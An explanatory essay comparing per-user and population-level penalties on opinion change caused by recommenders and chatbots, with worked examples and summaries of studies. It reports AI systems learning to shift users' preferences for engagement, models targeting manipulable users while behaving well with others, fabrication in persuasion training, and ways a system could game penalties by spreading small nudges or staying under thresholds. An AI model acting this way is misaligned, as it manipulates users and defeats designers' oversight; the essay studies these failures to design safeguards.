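# Penalizing opinion change caused by AI: adding up individual changes or measuring the population's distribution

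## Opinion change as a side effect, and two ways to add it up

A penalty on induced opinion change is a term in an AI system's training objective that lowers the system's reward when people's opinions move away from where they would otherwise have been. It matters most for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees next, and chatbots, which answer questions and hold conversations. Both reach many people and shift some opinions even when nobody has asked them to persuade anyone. To penalize these shifts, a designer has to reduce many changes in opinion to a single number, either by scoring each person's change and adding up the scores, or by comparing the whole population's opinions with what they would otherwise have been.

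### How opinions move as a by-product

Designers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores what the system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For a recommender, the score is usually some form of engagement, such as clicks. For a chatbot, it may be a thumbs-up from the user or a check on whether the system completed its task. People's opinions affect these scores without being part of them, since what people believe and like strongly influences what they click on and approve of.

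*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict, and its score doesn't show which it did. The paper tests this in a simulated news recommender by adding an outer training loop that repeatedly replaces the worst-performing copies of the system with the best-performing ones. With this loop, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, although the performance measure had not changed.

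Optimizing for engagement creates a similar incentive. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system that learns to maximize long-run engagement therefore gains by moving people towards those preferences. The usual metrics don't score the change itself, so a recommender could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

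*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. Bob dislikes conspiracy content, so he rates his first exposure to it at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive after three. Over any period longer than two steps, a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore show him conspiracy content every time, even though before the first exposure, Bob would never have wanted that.

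Chatbots can learn something comparable from user feedback. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this behaviour.

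Opinions can also move without any such incentive, because a system's answers lean one way. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some versions of the model were instructed to hold one side or the other, one had no assigned stance, and none was told to persuade. The version with no assigned stance also moved opinions, in the pro-feminist direction. Frantzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already leaned that way, which would mean it pushes everyone who raises the subject in roughly the same direction.

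In a field experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of opinions on policy and current political news by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The experiment shows that both changed, but it does not establish that the feed shifted opinions because doing so raised engagement. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect on their opinions, probably in part because they kept following the accounts they had found through it.

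### What a side-effect penalty does

Research on side effects started with physical examples. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a robot that has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. If the reward counts only speed, the robot breaks the vase. Listing every object that a robot should leave alone is hopeless in a rich environment, so the designer subtracts a general charge for disturbing things:

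total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline state is a reference situation, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β weights the penalty for deviation relative to success at the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat these as three separate design decisions, each of which can go wrong in its own ways.

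Suppose a chatbot can answer in either of two styles. A forceful style earns a task reward of 10 and causes a deviation of 3, while a neutral style earns 9 and causes a deviation of 0.5. With a penalty weight β of 0.2, the totals are 9.4 and 8.9, so training favours the forceful style. With β at 1, they are 7 and 8.5, so training favours the neutral style. The preference switches at β = 0.4. Because the penalty depends on the measured deviation, a change with a small value of d receives only a small penalty at any moderate β.

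The weight also allows for necessary side effects. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the broken eggs. Some opinion change is necessary too. A person who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true may change their mind on hearing the answer, and that is the point of asking. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the former, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. A penalty on all induced change gives the system an incentive to keep people as they are, and unless the designer adds a further distinction, it penalizes change caused by a sound argument in the same way as change caused by a trick.

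Applying the formula to opinions requires three definitions. A person's *position* is their opinion on one issue, written as a number on a scale. The *baseline* is the situation against which the designer measures change, for instance the person's starting position, or the position they would have reached over the same period without the system. The *induced change* is the person's position with the system minus their position under the baseline, so it has both a direction and a size. Every penalty on induced change depends on a baseline, which is difficult to choose. Using starting positions penalizes the system for changes that people would have made anyway. Nobody can directly observe the positions people would have reached without the system, and the X experiment suggests that switching a system off does not restore them.

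With a baseline to compare against, Carroll and colleagues (2022) could penalize preference shifts when training a recommender. How to measure deviation across a whole population is still an open question.

### Score and then add, or pool and then score

Consider a table with one row per person, where one column holds each person's position under the baseline and the next holds their position with the system. A *per-user penalty* scores the difference between the two positions in each row and adds up the scores. A *population penalty* compares the distributions of positions in the two columns, meaning how many people are at each point of the scale. Shuffling either column on its own would leave the population penalty the same, because it doesn't depend on who holds which position, but would generally change the per-user penalty.

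A designer can have reasons to care about both individual opinion changes and the population's distribution of opinions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, names respect for individual users and the health of "group epistemics", roughly the way a society reasons together. It adds that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Respect for individuals is a reason to count each person's change, while the effect on society is mostly a reason to measure the distribution.

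The two calculations can give quite different impressions of the same data. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six chatbots. Three quarters of them discussed policy proposals, and a control group talked about travel. Nobody instructed the chatbots to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 10, people in the discussion group changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about AI chatbots. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out opinions are, rose by only 0.11 and 0.10 respectively.

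Both pairs of numbers can be correct, because many individual changes can cancel out when some people go up and others go down, leaving the overall spread almost unchanged. But both are imperfect measures of the chatbots' effect. The first pair compares people with their starting positions, so it presumably includes some of the variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice. The second shows a rise in spread, but its difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

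### Four changes to one population

A made-up population of 1,000 people makes the choice easier to examine. Each person has a position on one issue, on a scale from −10 (fully against) to +10 (fully in favour). In the baseline, 500 people are at −5 and 500 are at +5. To avoid the baseline problem, we assume that nobody would move without the AI system, so the baseline positions are the same as the starting positions. The system then causes one of four changes.

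| Change | What happens | Positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone moves up by 0.1 | 500 at −4.9, 500 at +5.1 |
| B | Ten people go from −5 to +5 | 490 at −5, 510 at +5 |
| C | 250 people on each side swap sides | 500 at −5, 500 at +5 |
| D | Each side moves one point outward | 500 at −6, 500 at +6 |

It is worth deciding which of these should worry us before seeing any scores, because we can judge a penalty only by how well it matches some prior view of what is bad.

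The uniform push in A is too slight for anyone to notice in themselves. In this population it moves nobody across the midpoint, because nobody starts near zero. But a real electorate includes undecided people, and the same push would tip some of them, all in one direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes this worry about AI writing aids, where a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

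B leaves the views of 990 people unchanged and reverses those of ten. Whether that is alarming depends largely on why it happened. The ten may have read a good argument, or they may have been the most suggestible people in the population, a pattern Williams and Carroll found in their simulations.

With C, half the population ends up holding the opposite of its former view, but opinion polls taken before and after would show no change. Real swaps would never be this exact, but simulations suggest that something like C is possible. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) compares the average change in individuals' opinions with the Wasserstein distance between the starting and final distributions, which is the smallest average change in opinion that would turn one into the other. For some settings of the simulated recommender, individual opinions changed most where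 the distribution changed least.

In D, nobody changes sides and the average stays at zero, but the gap between the camps grows from 10 points to 12. This mean-preserving polarization will probably seem wrong to someone who cares whether the two camps can still find a compromise, though anyone who cares only about which side each person is on will see nothing wrong with it.

If the per-user penalty is a plain sum of absolute changes, it captures all the movement in A, because it counts the 0.1 a thousand times. The claim that adding up individual changes misses small nudges therefore depends on how the penalty scores each change before adding, or on a judgment that many pushes in one direction do more harm together than their sizes suggest. Comparing distributions does miss C, but the general claim that it also misses D is partly wrong.

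In D, a population penalty that compares the full distributions registers the move from ±5 to ±6, but one that compares only the averages gives zero. In C, the two distributions are identical, so no comparison between them can reveal that 500 people changed their minds. This also allows offsetting, in which a system makes a second change to cancel the first one's effect on the penalty.

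## How a summed per-user penalty works

A recommender or chatbot has no direct access to people's positions, with or without the system, so calculating a per-user penalty begins with estimates.

1. Infer the person's current position from their behaviour, such as the articles they click on or the messages they write.
2. Predict the position they would hold under the baseline.
3. Subtract the predicted position from the current one to get the induced change, and convert that change into a score.
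4. Add up everyone's scores, or average them.
5. Multiply the result by the penalty weight β and subtract it from the task reward.

Suppose a model trained on one reader's clicks estimates her position on a carbon tax at +2.0 and predicts that it would be +1.4 without the recommender. The estimated change caused by the recommender is +0.6. If the designer scores changes by their absolute size, hers adds 0.6 to the total penalty.

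A user's score doesn't depend on anyone else's position. This makes training simpler, because a designer can simulate one user at a time and subtract that user's penalty from the reward earned on that user. Predicting the baseline, the second step, is the hardest.

### Three ways to score a change

If δ is one person's induced change, absolute scoring uses |δ| and squared scoring uses δ². Threshold scoring ignores changes up to a limit, here 0.5, and uses |δ| for larger ones. The table gives the average score per person under each method for the made-up population of 1,000 people.

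| Change | Absolute | Squared | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone moves up by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B: ten people go from −5 to +5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C: 250 people on each side swap sides | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| D: each side moves one point outward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Absolute scoring gives A and B the same penalty because both total 100 points of movement, whether those points are spread across a thousand people or ten.

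Squared scoring gives ten complete reversals (B) the same penalty as everyone moving by one point (D). Moving one person by ten points adds as much to the total as moving a hundred people by one point each. That suits a designer who thinks overturning someone's view is far worse than adjusting it slightly, but it also gives A almost no penalty.

A designer might want a threshold because estimates of people's positions are noisy, and an apparent change of 0.1 may be only error. With the threshold, change A incurs no penalty, however many people it reaches. The threshold also gives the system an incentive to stop just short of it, since a change of 0.5 incurs no penalty and a change of 0.51 incurs a penalty of 0.51. Penalizing only the part of a change above the threshold removes this jump and gives penalties of 0, 0.095, 4.75 and 0.5 for changes A to D.

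These differences affect what the system learns to do. Suppose each of the four changes would raise the average task reward by 0.5, and β is 0.5. With absolute scoring, the net change in reward is +0.45 for A and B, 0 for D and −2 for C. With squared scoring, it is +0.495 for A, 0 for B and D, and −24.5 for C. Training would therefore favour both A and B under absolute scoring, but only A under squared scoring.

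### A recommender trained with the penalty

The idea of penalizing a recommender during training for the shifts it causes in users' preferences comes from Carroll and colleagues (2022). They knew of no earlier framework that considered a system's influence on users when choosing which system to deploy. Their penalty applies to preferences for content rather than opinions on an issue, although they ask what one of their results would mean if the preferences were political.

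In the simulation, each user's preference and each item of content is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At each step the recommender offers a selection of content, the user picks an item, and the user's preference may then shift.

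A real platform records only what it offered and what people chose, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from that history. They feed the estimate into an assumed choice rule, under which people are more likely to pick items they value more, and adjust the network to reduce the error between the predicted choice and the recorded one. They use 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training.

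Estimating preferences from clicks depends on the choice rule being roughly right. The network still estimated preferences well when the rule was somewhat wrong, but larger errors made the estimates worse. Different preferences can also lead to the same choices, so clicks alone aren't always enough to identify a user's preferences.

The paper uses two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which the network estimates from later choices. The second is "natural preference shifts." Ideally, these would be the changes a person would go through if they could take in all the available content and choose freely among it. Nobody has data on such a person, so the paper instead simulates how the same user's preferences would have developed under a recommender that selects content at random.

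**Scoring the difference.** The distance between actual and baseline preferences is a sum over time:

D = sum of (value of the chosen item under actual preferences − value of the same item under baseline preferences)

The training objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂:

engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(random)

(The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance instead of subtracting it, apparently a misprint.) Engagement is the value of the chosen items under actual preferences, so it appears inside both distances as well. Collecting the terms gives:

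(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × engagement + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under random-recommender preferences

The experiment gives the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. In this form, the objective rewards the recommender for content that people would also have valued if their preferences had followed the baseline, but it does not penalize preference change itself.

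### What happened in the simulation

The simulated users started with preferences around 130°. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random near 80° and especially near 270°, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. With random recommendations, preferences drifted mostly towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement drove them towards 270°. A myopic recommender, which maximizes engagement only at the current step, had a weaker effect in the same direction.

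The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated histories. These come from "oracle training", in which the recommender learns by interacting directly with the simulated users and the experimenters know exactly how the users' preferences change.

| | Myopic, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long-run, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
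| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under random-recommender preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the content users chose was worth almost nothing (−0.08) when judged by their original tastes. With the penalty, that figure rose to 6.21. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which the paper describes as slight.

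The penalized system predictably does well on the two baseline rows, which were part of its training objective. Plots of the users' preferences are better evidence, and they show the preferences staying closer to both baselines than they did without the penalty.

A real designer wouldn't know how users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely on the learned user model. When tested on the original simulated users, the penalized recommender scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 on initial preferences, close to the scores from oracle training. The learned model was less reliable for measuring preference shifts. For the unpenalized long-run recommender, its estimate of the value under random-recommender preferences was 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. Its estimates still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one.

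All of this was tested in a setting chosen so that a recommender would benefit from shifting preferences. The users followed a model from economics in which people move towards preferences they expect their feed to satisfy. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and the paper warns that capturing these might take much more data.

### Gaps that cancel

Subtracting the value under initial preferences from engagement gives the average distance D(initial). This is 7.57 for the unpenalized long-run recommender and −0.93 for the penalized one, which is odd because distances are not normally negative.

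Gaps can cancel out because the formula keeps the sign of each one. For example, suppose two users would be at 130° under the baseline but are now at 190°. The first picks an item at 190°, which is worth 1 to him now and would have been worth 0.5 under the baseline, so his gap is +0.5. The second picks an item at 130°, which is worth 0.5 to her now and would have been worth 1 under the baseline, so her gap is −0.5. Their gaps add up to zero, although both users' preferences have moved by 60°.

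Taking the absolute value of each gap would stop one user's gap from cancelling another's, but some shifts would still score zero. For example, an item at 160° is halfway between the old preference and the new one, so it has the same value under both and its gap is zero. To penalize the size of a shift, a designer has to compare the preferences themselves, and Carroll and colleagues say that other distances could replace theirs.

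The cancellation matters more for interpreting the results than for training, because an average distance near zero doesn't show that people's preferences stayed where they were. In training, the objective is a sum, so a negative gap for one user doesn't reduce the penalty for moving another. If current and initial preferences count equally, each of the two users above contributes 1.5 to the objective. A user who stayed at 130° and picked an item there would contribute 2, so the recommender still does best by leaving that user's preferences alone.

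### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a penalty on real users or on a language model. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, but they penalized something else. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in games based on historical London trials. Another language model played the juror, and the prosecutors were rewarded for how far they raised its belief that it should convict.

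Training increased the smaller prosecutor's average effect on that belief in a hard-to-persuade juror from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of made-up claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable strategies, a little training on honest examples, and a penalty for strategies such as fabrication and coercion. The reward still encouraged the largest possible change in belief, since the penalty applied to the means of persuasion.

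Wei and colleagues also looked at which strategies were associated with larger changes in belief. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeals had a positive association too. So, at least with a simulated juror, a large change in belief is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

### Does the penalty stop people from learning?

A penalty on all opinion change caused by an AI system penalizes learning as well as manipulation. If the penalty measures change from people's starting opinions, it also gives the system a reason to stop them from changing their minds on their own.

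Carroll and colleagues (2022) agree that a system shouldn't try to keep preferences static, and say that optimizing only for closeness to initial preferences would do that, which is one reason for the second baseline. They describe the combined objective as a hedge between several imperfect ideas of what is good for users, and argue that using an ordinary engagement objective is already a choice about preference shifts, because it gives them a value of zero. They also accept that their penalty will sometimes apply to harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

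To see how much the second baseline helps, suppose a woman starts at −2 on some issue and would drift to −1 without the system. We can measure the absolute distance from her final opinion to each of these baselines and average the two.

| Where she ends up | From starting position | From position without the system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, because the system holds her there | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
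| −1, because the system leaves her alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +3, because the system shows her good evidence | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Adding the second baseline removes the reward for holding her at −2, but the system still gains nothing by letting her drift. Good evidence still incurs by far the largest penalty. The reply from Carroll and colleagues partly addresses the worry about freezing people's views but barely addresses the one about learning.

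Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection to the 2022 penalty in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They like the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift, but think a random recommender is a poor test of which shifts are wrong, because some users welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. A recommender that changed his taste would help him, but the change could still count as a departure from the baseline.

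Ashton and Franklin propose learning people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. A recommender that could predict its effect on someone might also ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This would separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, which no rule based only on the size of a change can do. But they acknowledge that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences, and they leave open how easy that would be.

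### Eight ways to judge a system that changes people

The difficulty extends beyond this penalty. When an AI system's actions can change how a person evaluates those actions, the designer has to choose which version of the person's preferences to use when judging the system. Carroll and colleagues (2024) model such situations and compare eight ways of making that choice.

| Objective | How it judges the system | Main problem |
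|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Can reward moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Ignores any objections they had before the system influenced them |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
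| Constrained real-time reward | By their current preferences, which must develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | By their current preferences, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
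| ParetoUD | By all the preferences they could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Each objective either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. The row on initial reward shows how freezing initial preferences can go wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measures his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later loses interest by chance, the best policy is to draw him back in. Measuring his preferences again from time to time might not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

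The paper places the 2022 penalty under natural shifts reward and uses a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show what can go wrong with it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. If an AI assistant encouraged him, he would become a poet and then hate it. Without the assistant, he would still want to be a poet, and that preference favours the encouragement, even though the encouragement would change the preference and leave him unhappy.

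Judging a system by someone's baseline preferences is therefore different from leaving those preferences alone. But the match with the 2022 objective is only approximate, because that objective also includes current engagement, under which Derek's later unhappiness would count against the encouragement.

A penalty on the distance between the preferences themselves would discourage pushing Derek towards poetry. But if its weight were very large, it would come close to the constrained objective in the table, and in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy under that constraint is to do nothing. A moderate weight lets the system be useful but also allows some influence.

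The examples are deliberately simple. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, partly because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences should count when someone changes.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) view influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to limit it instead of penalizing all of it. At each step, they measure the distance between the preferences they expect a person to have with the system and those they expect under a baseline policy. They limit both the distance at each step and its total over time. Changes within both limits are not penalized. The proposal is formal, and the paper includes no experiments.

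Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but as written it limits how far a person is from the baseline at any one time. The total counts a lasting change again at every step, so a one-point shift that lasts for ten steps adds ten points. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it would register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push someone up or down by the same amount.

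Their treatment of the baseline is more helpful for the problem of learning, because the baseline can include some influence. For an educational system, they suggest, it could be a human tutor. Anything a pupil would also have learned from the tutor would then add nothing to the penalty, although the designer would have to predict what that pupil would have come to think with a tutor.

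## Why many small nudges in one direction cost little

A chatbot with a million users could shift public opinion without changing any one person's mind much. A per-user penalty may do little to discourage this, for four reasons. Adding up the sizes of people's changes leaves out their direction. Squaring the changes makes the penalty for small ones tiny, and a threshold removes the penalty for any change below it. Errors in measuring opinions can also hide small changes, even when the designer uses neither squares nor thresholds.

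### The sum leaves out direction

Suppose a system moves each of 1,000 people by 0.1 points on the scale from −10 to +10. It could move all of them up, or 500 up and 500 down. The average penalty per person is the same either way, 0.1 if the penalty is the absolute change and 0.01 if it is the squared change. But moving everyone up raises the population's average opinion by 0.1, while the mixed pattern leaves it unchanged.

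The mean shift cannot exceed the average size of the individual changes, and the two are equal only when no two people move in opposite directions. For any given penalty under absolute scoring, a system therefore shifts the average furthest by pushing everyone the same way. Pushes in random directions mostly cancel out. If each person moved by 0.1 in a direction decided by a coin toss, the average would typically move by 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of people, which is about 0.003 for a thousand people and 0.0001 for a million. With a million users, pushing everyone the same way would shift the average about a thousand times as far as random pushes would, for the same penalty.

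A little algebra shows what is missing from the sum. Suppose the designer thinks that harm to society grows with the square of the total movement, so that doubling a shift in public opinion makes it four times as bad. If δᵢ is the induced change in person i, the square of the total is:

(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)² = sum of δᵢ² over all people + sum of δᵢδⱼ over all pairs of different people (counting each pair twice)

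When a thousand people each move up by 0.1 points, the total movement is 100 points and its square is 10,000. The squares of the individual movements contribute 10 of this, and the cross terms between pairs of people contribute the other 9,990. A pair's term is positive if both people move the same way and negative if they move in opposite directions. A per-user penalty scores one person at a time, so it can't include these terms under any scoring rule.

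Whether that is a flaw depends on what the penalty is for. A person whose opinion is moved up the scale has as much reason to complain as someone whose opinion is moved down, so the argument for counting direction depends on collective effects like the one Anthropic's constitution describes.

### Squaring makes it cheaper to spread a push thinly

Change A moves all 1,000 people up by 0.1, and change B moves ten people from −5 to +5. Both raise the average position by 0.1, but squaring each person's change makes the total penalty for B 100 times as large as for A.

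The same thing happens at any scale. Raising the average of n people by m takes nm points of movement. If k people share that movement equally, each of them moves by nm/k, and the total squared score is:

k × (nm/k)² = n²m²/k

For a given mean shift in opinion, dividing the change equally among twice as many people halves the penalty. The penalty is smallest when everyone moves by the same small amount.

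With squared scoring, a small enough nudge also always increases the system's total reward if it brings any task reward. Suppose a system gains r in task reward for each point it moves a person in some direction, perhaps because people at that end of the scale click more. With absolute scoring, a nudge of size δ changes the total reward by rδ − βδ, where β is the weight on the penalty, so every nudge lowers the total if r is smaller than β. With squared scoring, the change is rδ − βδ², which is positive for small nudges and highest at δ = r/(2β).

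When r is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the system gains nothing by nudging anyone under absolute scoring. Under squared scoring, it scores highest by nudging every user by 0.1, which is change A. Raising β to 5 only shrinks the best nudge to 0.01. Across a million users, nudges of that size add up to 10,000 points, the same total as moving 1,000 people from −5 to +5.

Under absolute scoring, however, if r is larger than β, the reward exceeds the penalty for a change of any size, so the system gains by moving people as far as it can.

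### Thresholds and limits let small nudges through free

With a threshold of 0.5, a system can move all 1,000 people by 0.5 and incur no penalty. This raises the average position by 0.5. Moving fifty people from −5 to +5 would raise the average by the same amount, but would incur an average penalty of 0.5 per person.

Small changes can also build up if the designer keeps updating the baseline, for example by measuring each person's starting position again every month. A nudge of 0.4 points a month then stays under the threshold every time but adds up to 4.8 points over a year. Keeping the original baseline for the whole year would catch this in the second month, when the total change reaches 0.8 points.

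The limit on total change that Kanwal and Tran propose would eventually catch a lasting change too. But the limit applies to each person separately, so a system can move a million people in the same direction from the baseline while keeping each of them just within their limit.

Designers could simply lower the threshold, but one close to zero would no longer filter out errors in the estimates.

### Noise hides nudges even from an absolute sum

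Absolute scoring with no threshold counts a change of 0.1 as 0.1, so it avoids penalizing small nudges too lightly, but only if the designer knows how far people really moved.

Suppose true opinions in a population have a standard deviation of 1, and a system moves everyone up by 0.034, the effect Kalla (2026) measured in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* for a chatbot that covertly argued with its users. Suppose also that the designer measures each person's opinion before and after, each time with a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. That would be fairly good for a survey question, because 80% of the variation in people's answers would reflect real differences between them.

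When the designer subtracts one measurement from the other, the two errors combine into one with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If the errors are normally distributed, the average size of the combined error is 0.71 × √(2/π), or about 0.56. So even if nobody's opinion changes, the average measured change is about 0.56, more than sixteen times the size of the nudge.

Adding the nudge barely changes this figure. People whose errors happened to point up now seem to have moved 0.034 further, while those whose errors pointed down seem to have moved 0.034 less. The two groups are almost the same size, so the effects nearly cancel.

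| True nudge to everyone | Measured average change | Increase caused by the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5642 | – |
| 0.034 | 0.5648 | 0.0007 |
| 0.36 | 0.6358 | 0.0716 |
| 1 | 1.0503 | 0.4861 |

A nudge of 1 raises the measured average change by about half the nudge's size, while a nudge of 0.034 raises it by about a fiftieth of its size. For small nudges, the measured average is approximately 0.564 × (1 + δ²), where δ is the size of the nudge. Because the increase depends on the square of the nudge, noise makes absolute scoring behave like squared scoring for small nudges, which the designer wanted to avoid.

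The increase of 0.0007 would be hard to detect even with a million people, because it is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the measured average. The designer would also need to know the standard deviation of the errors almost exactly. If it were 0.5006 instead of 0.5, the measured average would rise by the same amount without any nudge.

If the designer averages the signed changes instead of adding up their absolute values, upward and downward errors cancel, but the nudge remains because it is upward for everyone. Over a million people, this average has a standard error of 0.71/√1,000,000, or about 0.0007. The nudge of 0.034 is about 48 times as large, so the designer would almost certainly detect it. This assumes that the errors aren't biased in one direction and that nothing else moved opinions in the meantime, but it uses the same measurements as the absolute sum.

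Taking more measurements of each person would help only partly. With a hundred independent measurements before and a hundred after, the nudge would raise the measured average change by 0.0064, about a fifth of the nudge's true size. A mean-shift term added to the penalty would use the signed average instead.

### What a small shift does in a close vote

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is negligible for most purposes, but it matters when a majority decides, because a small change in the average can then change the outcome.

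If a population's opinions follow a normal distribution centred on the midpoint between "against" and "in favour", their density is highest at that midpoint, at about 0.4 per standard deviation. Moving everyone 0.034 standard deviations towards "in favour" therefore takes 0.4 × 0.034, or about 1.4% of the population, across the midpoint. Support rises from 50% to 51.4%, and the margin over opposition grows by 2.7 percentage points because each person who crosses leaves one side and joins the other.

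The same nudge reverses the result if it lifts support from 49% to 50.4%, but not if it lifts support from 30% to 31.2%. In the made-up population, nobody crosses from one side to the other. A nudge of this size has a large effect only where opinion is closely divided and many people are near the middle.

A system could also raise the average of a million people by 0.034 by moving 17,000 of them two standard deviations each, from −1 to +1. This would move 1.7% of the population across the midpoint, not much more than the uniform nudge does. The penalties for the two approaches differ far more. The table gives the average score per person, except in the last row, which gives the increase in the measured score.

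| Scoring | A million people move by 0.034 | 17,000 people move by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Squared | 0.0012 | 0.068 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Absolute, with noise of 0.5 on each measurement | 0.0007 | 0.024 |

With squared scoring, the conversions cost almost sixty times as much as the nudges, for a similar effect on the vote.

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who studies AI writing aids, told Science News that changing an election's outcome takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. If a uniform nudge moves 1.4% of people across the midpoint of a survey question, it would have to reach about 1.5 million people to move 20,000. Not everyone who crosses the midpoint will vote differently, so the nudge would have to reach even more people to change that many votes.

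### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of this depends on how large real nudges are and whether they push in the same direction. Kalla's field experiment is the best evidence on their size because it measured a chatbot's effect on people using it for their own purposes.

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

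Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The normal-distribution calculation gives 1.4 and 14 points, so it is reasonably accurate for the small effect but inaccurate for the large one.

The small estimate is probably not very precise. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. A simple comparison between two of them would then have a standard error of about 0.044. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce this to about 0.026, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers. On these assumptions, the data would be compatible with no effect or with an effect twice as large as the estimate, both of which are far below 0.36.

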